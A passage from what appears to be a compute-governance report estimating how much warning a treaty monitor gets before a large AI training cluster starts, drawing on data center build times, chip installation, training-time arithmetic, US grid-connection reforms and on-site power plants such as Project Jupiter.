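Phillips-Robins and colleagues analyzed Epoch AI's data as of April 2026, which covered 23 US sites, 20 of them with start dates. Sites that relied mainly on their own power plants took an average of 13 months from the start date to the first phase of operation, while those that relied mainly on the grid took 25 months. Some of the end dates were still forecasts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a summary page from November 2026, similarly says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

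The 12-month gap suggests that many grid-connected builds are waiting for power, or going slowly because there is no point in finishing before it arrives. The two groups also differ in other ways, since some of the fastest builders in the industry built sites with their own power. But 13 months is good evidence of how fast builders can go when they don't have to wait for the grid.

For their financial model, Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised the averages to 18 and 30 months, reasoning that grid queues are growing and that Epoch AI may tend to pick unusually fast projects. The adjustments make sense for an investor, who loses money if a project opens late. For a monitor, as with waits for power, it is safer to plan on the shorter figure, and some sites will take less than 13 months.

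### Faster builds and Meta's tents

In *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), SynMax, a company that tracks construction by satellite, found that the median build was five months shorter than before. The report covers 138 US projects that were due to come online in 2025, totaling 9 GW, or 82% of that year's expected additions. SynMax checked weekly images for land clearing, the first structure and the end of construction. Large campuses went up as fast as smaller facilities, and sometimes faster. SynMax credits standard modular designs, closer control of suppliers and temporary structures.

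SynMax sells this data, and its report ends by inviting readers to buy a forecast for a particular project. The report gives the five-month difference but not the median. It also doesn't make clear what it compares the 2025 builds with. The method section refers to SynMax's historical data, while another passage refers to "legacy baseline assumptions", meaning the figures that planners had been using. If planners had been too pessimistic, part of the five months is a correction to old forecasts, not a gain in speed. The median also leaves out extreme delays and the fastest builds.

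Those fastest builds were Meta's. In 2025 the company began putting AI chips in tents, climate-controlled fabric structures with prefabricated power and cooling units. This let Meta install chips while it was still constructing the permanent buildings. At the site SynMax describes, crews began clearing land on April 27, 2025, and the first structures appeared eight weeks later, on June 22. SynMax calls it the fastest single project in its data but doesn't publish the date the chips started running.

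Meta's 11 projects as a group took longer than the industry average, so a monitor can't assume that the company will build everything quickly. The tents show how fast a developer can build when speed matters more than durability. They also make the roof a less reliable starting point for estimates, because chips in a tent next door could begin training before a permanent roof has been up for 150 days.

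### A promised build and an actual one

The cloud company Nebius has a campus in Vineland, New Jersey, that illustrates the difference between a fast plan and a fast build. Its developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025, DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, using precast concrete and a large amount of prefabricated equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed what followed from company statements and satellite images:

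| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | DataOne publishes targets of 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year |
| June 2025 | DataOne acknowledges a delay to August |
| September 2025 | An executive describes delivery of the 50 MW building as imminent, but images show only enough chillers for 25 MW |
| October 2025 | The first 25 MW is delivered, judging by the chillers |
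| Mid-December 2025 | Crews are still installing the second set of chillers |
| January or February 2026 | The full 50 MW is complete, by SemiAnalysis's estimate |

By this account, the first 50 MW took 10 to 11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast for the industry. The shell went up very quickly, but late deliveries added about two months, and fitting the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer than planned.

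SynMax disagrees about how far along the site was. For *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026), it flew a drone with a heat camera over the campus on March 9, 2026. The first building looked finished, but its installed cooling equipment was uniformly cold. SynMax concluded that the building had no power, since a working data center of that size would give off heat the camera could detect.

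The firms may disagree partly because they measured different things. Chillers on a roof are evidence that a building can cool 50 MW of computers, but they don't prove that anyone has switched the computers on. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because Knuhtsen and colleagues thought roughly 25 MW was energized in December. By either firm's account, the site took more than twice as long as promised to get from plan to working chips, and if SynMax is right, it took more than 12 months.

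Core Scientific, which hosts computers for other firms, had similar trouble at its campus in Denton, Texas. It planned to begin delivering space to the cloud company CoreWeave by mid-2025, but ran into permit problems, a redesign for Nvidia's GB200 servers, and bad weather. Images from late October 2025 showed several buildings without chillers. Delays are common even at big companies' sites. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports a forecast, based on SynMax data, that major projects will miss their 2026 deadlines by more than three months.

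An optimistic date is still useful to a monitor because developers rarely beat their published schedules, so the promised opening is a reasonable guess at the earliest possible one. A monitor who prepared for Nebius to start in July 2025 would have been ready far too early and wasted some effort, but one who assumed a standard two-year build would have expected nothing before March 2027.

### From delivered chips to a working cluster

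Chips are the most expensive part of an AI data center, so companies try not to let them sit idle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that suppliers typically deliver them at the end of construction. When Epoch AI has to guess which chips a new site contains, it assumes they were sold one quarter earlier. Epoch AI's *Methodology* presents this lag as an assumption, not a measurement, but it suggests that the interval is short. Those three months would have to cover shipping, installation and testing.

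The largest known examples are consistent with this. xAI built its Colossus 1 cluster in a reported 122 days, so installing and testing its 100,000 H100s must have taken less than that. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips were running about six months after the first delivery, though some would have been running much sooner.

Newer servers also leave less to assemble on site. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 12,500 eight-chip servers. About 550 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each, provide the same computing capacity.

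Three months is a reasonable central estimate for I in the formula for the cluster's start date if the chips arrive once the building and its power are both ready. If the developer has already installed the racks and is waiting for the utility, one month or less is more realistic. A monitor who sees racks going into a building without power should treat the energization date as almost the same as the start date.

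Developers have to order the chips months before they arrive. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, compared with one to two years to construct a data center. Meta, for example, waited six months for 10,000 chips of an older Nvidia model. If a building takes 24 months and the chips arrive in month 21, a half-year wait means the developer has to order them in month 15. If the developer filed the load request two years before breaking ground, the chip order comes 39 months after the request.

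That gap could shrink if chips become scarcer. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts 40 campuses, totaling more than 24 GW, in advanced construction for delivery in 2027. Most already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment, and according to the subtitle, the shortage "could move to chips". Developers would then have to order earlier, and some finished buildings might stand empty until their chips arrived. If an empty building already had a live grid connection, a monitor would have only the installation time as warning, perhaps three months from the first truckload of racks.

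Earlier chip orders may not reveal much about a particular site, because a company with several campuses can buy chips in bulk and send them to whichever building is ready first. Observers may learn who bought the chips long before the location is clear.

### From first operation to one gigawatt

Epoch AI's best-known figure covers a longer interval, from the start of construction to 1 GW. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years to get there. Epoch AI was following 13 large US data centers at the time, and the range rested partly on forecasts. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

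In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW during the first seven months of 2026. A year later, it put the computing equipment at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at 676 MW. Epoch AI usually adds about 20% for cooling and other overhead at the largest cloud companies' sites. That would bring Prometheus to roughly 810 MW, but Epoch AI had expected it to reach 1 GW in May. The same calculation gives about 760 MW for Microsoft's site near Atlanta, which was forecast to reach about 1 GW in March. The companies may have fallen behind schedule, or Epoch AI may have revised its estimates of the sites' power use.

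New Carlisle was further ahead, with 1,037 MW of computing equipment. It had started operating in June 2025, and Epoch AI had expected it to reach 1 GW of total power in January 2026, about seven months later. In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's larger Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would start in March 2026 and that the whole campus would be running by September 2027, 18 months later.

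A gigawatt is a poor milestone for enforcing a limit on AI training. According to Epoch AI, New Carlisle already had about 300,000 H100-equivalents when it began operating. The relevant date under any of the proposed limits was June 2025. The range of "1 to 3.6 years" overstates the time available before a violation, because it includes months when a cluster is already large enough for one.

### How soon a run could cross a limit

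Once the cluster works, the time it needs to reach a treaty's limit depends on three numbers:

training time = limit ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization)

*Utilization* is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for one another, or while engineers fix faults. A reasonable figure for a large run is 40%.

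An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training until recently. 100,000 of them have a combined peak of 10^20 operations a second and deliver 4×10^19 at 40% utilization. At that rate, a training run would reach a limit of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and a limit of 10^24 in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

Developers can train faster by using less precise numbers. According to Epoch AI, most training of leading models now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This also explains why, by Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of this size would pass 10^24 operations in under three hours. Those figures imply about 10^15 useful operations a second from each chip, which an H100 can manage at half its peak 8-bit speed.

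Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe Nvidia's GB200 racks as the most common choice for very large projects in 2026. The chips in these racks are faster still, and each can perform about 5×10^15 8-bit operations a second. The table applies the same 40% to 100,000 of these chips and to the whole New Carlisle campus, which has Amazon's own chips. Epoch AI estimates the campus's peak speed at 1.62×10^21 operations a second.

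| Cluster | Operations a second at 40% utilization | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, 16-bit | 4×10^19 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 H100s, 8-bit | 8×10^19 | 3.5 hours | 15 days | 5 months |
| 100,000 GB200 chips, 8-bit | 2×10^20 | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 2 months |
| New Carlisle campus, 8-bit | 6.5×10^20 | 26 minutes | 43 hours | 18 days |

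The 100,000 GB200 chips would need about 175 MW, compared with 130 MW for the H100s. But even on 130 MW, GB200 racks would reach 10^26 FLOP in about eight days.

The New Carlisle row gives an upper bound on speed. It assumes that Anthropic would devote every chip on the campus to one run and that the buildings' networks could support it, though Epoch AI cautions that a campus's buildings may not be networked together. Utilization may also fall as the number of chips grows, and at 20% all the times in the table would double. Still, the campus is fast enough that these corrections matter little. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the training of xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, at about 5×10^26 operations. At 40% utilization, New Carlisle could repeat that in about nine days.

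If officials care only about stopping a run before it crosses the limit, they can add the training time to the margin. With a limit of 10^26, this adds a month on 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers, which is enough for the two-week investigation possible when everyone cooperates. On 100,000 GB200 chips, the run would cross the limit about a week before the investigation ended.

### When a site's use is settled

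Developers decide fairly early whether a building will be able to hold modern AI chips, because this affects the design. According to Epoch AI's overview, an ordinary data center uses about 10 kilowatts per rack, while a GB200 rack uses more than 100 and needs liquid cooling. Core Scientific found that changing the design late is expensive. Building plans or an equipment order can therefore identify a probable AI site before any chips arrive, but a load request that gives only megawatts can't.

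The developer may not know who will use the site until much later. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a data center developer and customers. A tenant can also leave after construction has begun, as Epoch AI notes OpenAI did with an expansion at Abilene. Even a finished site may be used by a company other than its owner. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI also lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha campus, but marks this as speculative.

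The decision to train a model can come last, because the same chips can train a new model or serve users of an existing one, and switching requires no new building or power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume in their financial model that a data center will mostly train models while its chips are new and then turn to serving users. An owner could also do the reverse. A developer that rents chips needs even less preparation. Epoch AI's analysis of lead times found that customers could reserve hundreds or low thousands of chips from cloud providers, in some cases only hours or days ahead, which is enough for a training run of about 10^24 operations.

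The network is the main physical constraint on a late switch from serving users to training. A large training run needs fast links among all its chips, while a site that serves users can run its chips in many separate groups. A site without those links would need more cabling and switches before it could train a leading model. But technicians install the network near the end of the build, inside a closed building, so an outside observer would get little notice from it.

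A company can therefore file an honest load request for a general-purpose data center and decide three or four years later to train a forbidden model there. The original file wouldn't reveal the plan because the plan didn't exist yet. A monitor would have to treat the site of any request large enough for a prohibited cluster as a possible training site until an inspector or a binding commitment rules that out.

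## Connection arrangements that shorten the wait

A company that can build a data center in little more than a year does not want to wait another three for electricity. Grid operators and regulators have responded with faster ways to connect, most of which ask the customer to give something up. To see how they affect the warning, it helps to write the ordinary wait as a sum:

time to power = studies and agreement + the longest of (local connection, grid upgrades, new power supply)

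A site that wants firm service has to wait for its local connection, grid upgrades and new power supply. The local connection is the substation and short line that join the site to the grid. Grid upgrades strengthen lines and substations farther away. New power supply means the plants a region must add before it can promise the customer electricity at all times. The faster arrangements either shorten the studies or let the customer start before the upgrades and plants are ready, but every site still needs its local connection.

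### Flexible service until the upgrades are finished

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) runs the grid in 17 states from northern Texas to Montana. It normally requires a customer to have enough generating capacity to serve its load, and that capacity often depends on upgrades that take years. Its conditional high impact large load service, or CHILLS, lets the customer start sooner. According to Utility Dive, the customer uses whatever transmission capacity is available for up to seven years, while crews build the upgrades or a new power plant comes fully into operation, and then moves to firm service.

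Until then, SPP can cut the customer's power when the lines are congested or the grid is in an emergency. SPP notes in a June 2026 post that a power plant at the same site makes a cut less likely.

This is a fairly small sacrifice for AI training, because a training run can save its progress at regular intervals and resume from the last save. If SPP cut a site's power 5% of the time, a run would take about 5% longer, plus the time spent repeating lost work after each restart. A site with enough backup generators might not stop at all. A developer planning a forbidden run would therefore have little reason to wait for firm service.

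With CHILLS, a cluster can get its first power without waiting for distant upgrades and new plants, though it still needs the study, the agreement and the local connection. Under the seven-year limit, a cluster could start training on flexible service years before the firm service date listed in the same file. In the warning formula, E is the date the flexible service starts, if that service supplies enough power for the cluster.

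PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, is preparing something similar. In December 2025 the federal regulator FERC ordered PJM to create new services for *co-located load*, meaning a data center or other customer that shares a site with a power plant. FERC (2026) describes one of them as an interim non-firm service that lasts until all the necessary network upgrades are complete. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a large data center that wanted full service under the old rules would probably have had to wait for all those upgrades. FERC asked for more changes in June 2026, and an August order (FERC 2026) noted that PJM planned to file details of the interim service within days.

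### Permanent flexible service

FERC's December order also covered customers willing to limit their use of the grid indefinitely. With *firm contract demand*, a customer fixes the most it will ever draw from the grid and covers the rest from the power plant next door. *Non-firm contract demand* gives more limited access that PJM can interrupt, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Willkie also describes a rule against "toggling", or switching between firm and non-firm service to exploit conditions in PJM's capacity market, where PJM pays power plants to be available.

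Permanent limits can save more construction than temporary ones because the utility never has to build for the site's full load. Suppose a 300 MW data center has a 200 MW power plant and contracts for 100 MW from the grid. The utility has to plan only for the 100 MW, and the upgrades may be small or unnecessary. But a monitor who estimated the cluster's size from the grid contract alone would expect about 75,000 H100s, although the site could hold about 225,000. For these sites, a monitor needs records for the power plant as well as the load.

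SPP is developing another option, called Price Adaptive Load Service, for customers that accept curtailment. In Texas, a 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires new loads of 75 MW or more that connect after the end of 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility cut them off in a grid emergency. Because every new site of that size must accept this, it doesn't get any developer a faster connection.

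### Group studies with fixed deadlines

ERCOT's batch process is meant to end the cycle of restudies. Engineers study a group of requests together and look for upgrades that serve the whole group, so they no longer learn partway through one customer's study that another has signed an agreement.

Studying requests in batches gives the developer less control over timing. A request that arrives just after a cutoff has to wait for the next batch, so some developers can wait longer even if the average wait falls. For example, if batches opened every six months and each study took six months, a developer would get results six to twelve months after filing, depending on the filing date. Construction would take as long as before.

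A project can also lose its place in a fixed schedule because of incomplete paperwork. PJM already studies power plants in groups, and Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* describes the case of a 750 MW project by the nuclear company Oklo. Oklo submitted its data, agreement and deposit on April 27, 2026. PJM identified six deficiencies in May and five more potential ones in June, including a modeling report that Oklo had not resubmitted. On August 3, PJM removed the project from the group. Oklo said it had fixed the original problems in time, but FERC rejected its complaint in September. Under similar rules, a large data center could lose months over a missing document, even if it had land and money.

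The cutoff dates are useful to a monitor because a government with access to the files could review and compare all the requests in a batch as soon as the batch closes.

### Customers who pay for or build the upgrades

Sometimes a utility's finances delay the connection. If it builds a substation for one customer who never arrives, its other customers may have to pay for it, so the utility may need special permission from its regulator before spending the money.

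In California, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) proposed a standard rule, Electric Rule 30, for customers that connect directly to its high-voltage lines. State regulators approved interim use of the rule in July 2025. The customer pays up front for the facilities it needs and can earn refunds later as PG&E collects revenue from its electricity use, so it bears more of the risk that the site will use less power than planned. In exchange, PG&E does not have to negotiate a special contract and seek approval for each project.

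This shortens the negotiation, and a customer that also builds some of the facilities itself may shorten construction. A large technology company can buy transformers in bulk before it chooses a site, then send them where they are needed. A company without a stockpile still waits the usual two to four years for delivery. Spending more does little to speed up new power lines.

These arrangements suit California because the state has enough power plants. Climate Solutions Law (2026) reports that CAISO, the state's main grid operator, does not face a systemic shortage of capacity and is focusing on finishing the plants and lines it has already identified. State forecasters expect data center demand on CAISO's grid to grow by only 1.8 GW by 2030. PJM is short of supply, so a customer there could pay for all the wires it needs and still not get firm service.

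### Studying a data center together with its own power plant

Where power supply is short, grid operators increasingly ask large customers to bring their own generation. If a customer pairs its data center with new or planned generation, SPP now studies the two together in 90 days instead of leaving the power plant in the separate generator queue. FERC (2026) accepted the process, subject to a condition, effective January 15, 2026. SPP says its new routes can lead to a connection agreement within those 90 days.

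The developer has to find a plant, and the plant's fast-track agreement ends five years after the plant starts commercial operation, according to Climate Solutions Law. An owner that wants to stay connected has to apply again through the ordinary generator process. After the study, someone still has to build the plant and the local connection. But a data center could use both of SPP's programs, finishing its paired study in three months and then, where spare capacity exists, running on CHILLS until the plant is ready.

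PJM wants to do something similar across its whole region. Under its Fast Energization plan, filed on November 16, 2026, PJM would study new power plants and large loads in a single process. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), this would cut the projected timeline from two years to one. Developers would first get quick screening results, then decide whether to meet financial and readiness requirements that are stricter than today's and apply earlier. The plan also includes interim service while crews build the upgrades.

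In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026), the transmission policy director of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argues that this "mega queue" would instead slow both new power plants and customer connections. The association's opposition deserves some weight because it represents large electricity buyers, who would gain from a fast process. The concern is plausible because a joint study links each project to more of the others. If a large power plant drops out, PJM may have to recalculate what it can offer nearby data centers. PJM's one-year figure is a projection for a process that nobody has yet run.

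### What is in force and what is proposed

In the United States, FERC regulates high-voltage transmission and wholesale power, while states regulate retail service to customers such as data centers. On October 23, 2025, the Energy Department issued a proposal to settle who should write the rules for connecting large loads. According to the law firm White & Case, the department asserted that FERC has jurisdiction over large loads that connect directly to the interstate transmission system, and offered common principles for facilities of 20 MW or more. A cluster of about 15,000 H100s would meet that threshold.

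FERC took a regional approach on June 18, 2026, ordering the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their existing rules or propose new ones within 60 days. The orders cover five areas, including faster studies, service for flexible loads, and joint studies of loads and nearby power plants. FERC left retail rates and the siting of power plants to the states, and said it did not intend to disrupt agreements that customers had already made or were negotiating. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own, as Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*.

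In August FERC extended the deadline to mid-November. Meanwhile PJM had asked for permission to make some new data centers cut demand before other customers when power is scarce. PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) explains that this would apply to new large loads without enough supply of their own. The arrangement would have begun in June 2027.

FERC rejected most of this plan on October 9. It found that parts appeared to fall outside its jurisdiction, because they would decide which retail customers lose power, and that PJM had not shown the rest to be fair. It accepted only PJM's definition of a large load (50 MW or more) and a registry of such loads. PJM's board had pointed out that the rejected service did not concern the physical connection of a site, so the decision did not lengthen any study or construction schedule. It did leave PJM without a way to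 promise service to more data centers than its power plants can support.

On November 16, grid operators filed their answers to the June orders. Besides PJM's one-year review, the filings covered flexible loads, customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer cost accounting (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Five operators made major proposals (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). FERC had not ruled on the proposals as of early December. PJM asked for 60 days of public comment and a decision within 120 days, which would be by mid-March 2027.

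| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SPP's 90-day study of a load with its own plant | In force since January 15, 2026 |
| SPP's CHILLS | FERC approved it in the first half of 2026 |
| PJM's services for co-located load | FERC ordered them in December 2025; PJM has been revising the terms |
| ERCOT's batch studies | In use since mid-2026 |
| PG&E's Rule 30 | State regulators approved interim use in July 2025 |
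| PJM's registry of loads of 50 MW or more | In force since October 12, 2026 |
| PJM's plan to curtail new loads first | FERC rejected it on October 9, 2026 |
| PJM's one-year joint study | Proposed on November 16, 2026 |

According to a mid-2026 summary by the law firm Day Pitney, MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, intended to file a parallel study process for large loads around the end of September, and New York's operator was aiming for about March 2027. Because more changes are coming, a monitor would have to recheck each region's rules at least twice a year.

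The June orders also do not cover large parts of the country. They apply only to the six regional operators, as the energy research group RMI notes, although FERC encouraged other utilities to respond. Georgia Power is outside those regions, and ERCOT was not among the six.

### How much time the faster routes save

The largest claimed time saving comes from a 2026 paper, which gives a wait of 1 to 1.5 years for first power under flexible service and 5 to 8 years for a conventional connection, a difference of 3.5 to 7 years. Both ranges come from policy and industry sources, not from a set of completed projects.

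The conventional range fits Northern Virginia but looks too long for the country as a whole. JLL puts the average wait at a little over four years, and CBRE gives a range of two to four. If the conventional wait is two to four years, flexible service that delivered power in 1 to 1.5 years would save between six months and three years.

If the study and agreement take three months, as SPP promises, the shorter range requires the local connection to be ready within another nine to fifteen months. That might work for a site beside a strong line if the developer or utility already has a transformer. If they have to order one and it takes two to four years to arrive, the total is 27 to 51 months. Cutting the study and agreement from a year to three months then saves only nine months, and accepting interruptions saves no more time unless the upgrades would have taken longer than the transformer.

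PJM's claim is more modest and easier to interpret. If PJM keeps to its schedule, the study will take one year instead of two, but PJM does not promise electricity within a year of the request.

Completed projects would settle the question, but the programs are too new to have produced many. SPP's June post describes its fast routes without naming a data center that has received power through them. Even a developer that applied on the first day of SPP's 90-day process would have received its results in mid-April 2026, leaving less than eight months for construction by early December. Interruptible service is much older than these programs, but we can learn little about how soon a new AI campus can connect from a factory or cryptocurrency mine that accepts occasional power cuts.

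A useful test would need four dates for each site: when the developer applied, when the utility offered to start firm service, when it offered to start flexible service, and when power arrived. The gap between the two offered dates would show how much time flexible service was expected to save, and the arrival date would show whether it did. Utilities should also record how often they cut each site's power, since a service with frequent cuts may attract few developers.

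Until those figures exist, a monitor should assume that a well-prepared developer in SPP's region could have power 12 to 18 months after applying. This figure is cautious, and most sites will probably take longer.

### What a monitor loses and gains

Whether a faster connection shortens the warning depends on which part of the wait disappears and when the monitor recognizes the site. In an invented example, an ordinary connection needs 24 months of studies and negotiation, followed by 24 months of upgrades. A one-year study halves the first part. Flexible service then lets the site start after nine months of work on its local connection. In each case, the building is ready when the power arrives, and the chips take three more months to install.

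| Connection | Cluster starts working | Warning if recognized at the signed agreement | Warning if recognized three months after filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Month 51 | 27 months | 48 months |
| One-year study | Month 39 | 27 months | 36 months |
| One-year study and flexible service | Month 24 | 12 months | 21 months |

If the monitor recognizes sites only when developers sign agreements, the faster study does not shorten its warning, because the months it saves come before the signature. Flexible service does shorten it, because it removes time after the signature. With both changes in place, recognizing a site early adds nine months of warning, almost as much as the total warning a monitor gets by waiting for the agreement.

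Construction time limits how short the warning can get. Sites with their own power have averaged 13 months from the start of construction to first operation. In the fastest case above, a developer that waited for the signed agreement before starting construction would finish the building in about month 25, after the power had arrived, and the cluster would start in month 28. To start the cluster in month 24, the developer has to begin building before it signs the grid agreement, and that construction could be visible in satellite images.

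Some of the new rules also make it easier to recognize a planned cluster early. Texas Senate Bill 6 directs state regulators to require developers of large sites to show that they control the land and to pay at least $100,000 for the initial study. Developers must also tell the utility whether they are pursuing a similar request whose approval would lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one. A monitor can use this disclosure to group requests that may be for the same cluster. The fee and the land records help separate serious projects from speculative ones, although $100,000 is trivial for a company planning to spend billions.

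The same law calls for information about backup generators. That could help identify a data center, because few factories install enough backup power to run everything on site. The backup information and the staged schedule that ERCOT now collects with each request together give a monitor a better idea of what a site is for than the megawatts alone.

In PJM, the registry may matter more to a monitor than the speed of the studies. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) explains that, until now, PJM has had no queue for large loads and has relied on local utilities to report them once a year for its demand forecast. Utilities fill in a form giving the probability that each project will materialize, and next year they will update it with additions, delays and cancellations. PJM (2026) set a deadline of September 4 for this year's requests, so a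 project that reached its utility the next day might not appear in PJM's data for another twelve months. That lag is tolerable if power takes four years to arrive, but a developer with flexible service could be close to starting up by then.

The registry could remove most of that delay if utilities update it as requests arrive. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) lists each site's size, location, in-service date, backup generation and fuel among the data the registry would track. States, utilities and regulators would have access, subject to confidentiality rules. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has urged PJM to go further and "continuously track" whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or canceled. The department wants this tracking so that the right customers pay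 for new power plants, but it would also provide the dates missing from estimates of time to power.

The 50 MW threshold leaves a gap, because a site just below it could run about 38,000 H100s, or Nvidia GB200 racks equivalent to about 72,000 H100s, which is far more than a strict treaty would allow. The registry also needs a clear definition of "in-service date". If a utility enters the date of firm service for a site that starts on interim service, the site could begin operating years before the registered date.

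Another proposal would help show what a site is for. On October 21, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, asked FERC to approve new registration categories for owners and operators of "computational loads". According to Troutman Energy Report, NERC made the request because it is concerned about how these sites behave electrically. If FERC agrees, an official list would distinguish large computing sites from paper mills and smelters, though not necessarily AI clusters from cryptocurrency mines. The list would give advance warning only if companies had to register while still planning or building their sites.

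Developers can choose among regions, so the worst case for monitoring would be a utility that connects them quickly, asks few questions and reports its large customers once a year. A treaty could address this by requiring every utility to report requests above a common threshold within a few days, including the requested size, the staged schedule and the earliest date any service, firm or flexible, could start.

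## AI clusters powered without a new grid connection

A new grid connection begins with a load request, but some AI clusters start up without one because the developer has built a power plant, taken over a site that already had power, or put new chips in an old data center. In other cases, the developer files a request, but the cluster is running well before the grid delivers any power. These are ordinary commercial choices, and most leave records outside the utility's files.

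### On-site generation

Data center developers increasingly build their own power plants, usually gas-fired, an arrangement the industry calls "behind the meter". Early in 2026, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 46 US data centers that planned to do this, with a total of 56 GW of generation. In a later edition, Thomas put the total at 59 sites and about 90 GW, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country.

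Most of these plants have not been built. About 2 GW was running in mid-2026, three-quarters of it at xAI's sites near Memphis. Another 36% of the planned capacity had permits, and 60% had only been announced or was in early planning. Thomas expects about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later, depending largely on permits.

Small generators waste fuel, but an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, by Thomas's estimate. At that rate, a 100 MW site that opens two years early brings in at least $2 billion more. The wait for a power plant depends on the type of machine. The largest and most efficient turbines are nearly impossible to get, so developers buy almost anything else:

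| Equipment | Published timing |
|---|---|
| Heavy-duty gas turbines | Delivery as late as the early 2030s, then 1 to 2 years to install |
| Turbines derived from aircraft engines | About 13 months from the first order to a finished ten-turbine plant at OpenAI's Abilene campus |
| Gas engines | Delivery 8 to 19 months after a 2 GW order for a campus in West Virginia |
| Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it | Operation within about 7 months of a 328 MW agreement |
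| Trailer-mounted turbines | 14 days to install, according to the manufacturer |

Apart from the Abilene plant, these are mostly promises. The order date can also mislead, because developers buy generators in bulk before they know where each will go. Some buy used machines, or new ones that another project ordered but never installed, so a manufacturer's backlog of several years doesn't guarantee that much warning.

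Many sites start on their own power and join the grid later. At Abilene, gas turbines let large training runs begin before the full grid connection is ready, and can become backup generators afterward. In El Paso, Meta plans to run a data center entirely off the grid for five years on 813 small gas generators totaling 366 MW. The local utility will probably seek approval to connect it after that. If a load request appears only then, it will come about five years after the cluster starts, too late to give any warning. The utility helped arrange the generators, so the site may well appear in its files sooner, but not necessarily as a load request.

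Sites with their own power plants have averaged only 13 months from the start of construction to first operation, so a monitor who wants more notice needs a record from before construction. The most useful record is usually the application for an air permit, which developers in the United States generally need before building a gas-fired plant. The application often lists the model and capacity of each generator, and Thomas used such permits to find out what developers were really installing.

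### Project Jupiter's permits and pipeline

Project Jupiter is a campus under construction in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, where Oracle plans to run AI hardware for OpenAI. It is to have a *microgrid*, a power system that, as News From The States explains, does not tie into an existing grid. A monitor who read only load requests could miss one of the largest AI sites in the country. Other public records describe it in detail:

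| Date | Public record | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | County approval of $165 billion in bonds | The site, and a power plant of 700 to 900 MW |
| November 14, 2025 | Two applications for air permits | Gas-fired plants of up to 2.8 GW in total |
| January 29, 2026 | Application to FERC for a gas pipeline | A fuel supply for the site, planned for August 2026 |
| April 27, 2026 | New air-permit application | Fuel cells in place of turbines, up to 2.45 GW |
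| August 14, 2026 | Updated pipeline filing | Gas expected on February 1, 2027 |

The air-permit applications showed the public that the project was larger than developers had indicated. Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use* reports 2.8 GW in the applications, compared with the 700 to 900 MW indicated two months earlier. Some of the difference may be spare capacity, since a site with no grid connection needs extra generators in case some fail. Even so, a monitor using the larger figure would have expected a cluster of millions of H100-equivalents rather than about a million.

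They also helped outsiders trace the developer. The applicant was an obscure company, Acoma LLC, but El Chuqueño's *The Santa Teresa Data Center* reports that it listed the same street address as BorderPlex Digital Assets, the project's original promoter. In July 2026, Oracle (2026) submitted a comment supporting the revised application and identified itself as the tenant. A load request from an unknown company might not have revealed either BorderPlex or Oracle.

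The pipeline filing provides an independent check on the site's size. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pipeline would carry up to 400 million cubic feet of gas a day. That much gas contains about 117,000 megawatt-hours of energy, or 4,900 MW if burned steadily over a day. A plant that converts half of it into electricity would produce about 2,450 MW, which matches the planned capacity of the fuel cells. An inspector could make the same estimate for any site with its own gas supply, even if the developer had not mentioned computers.

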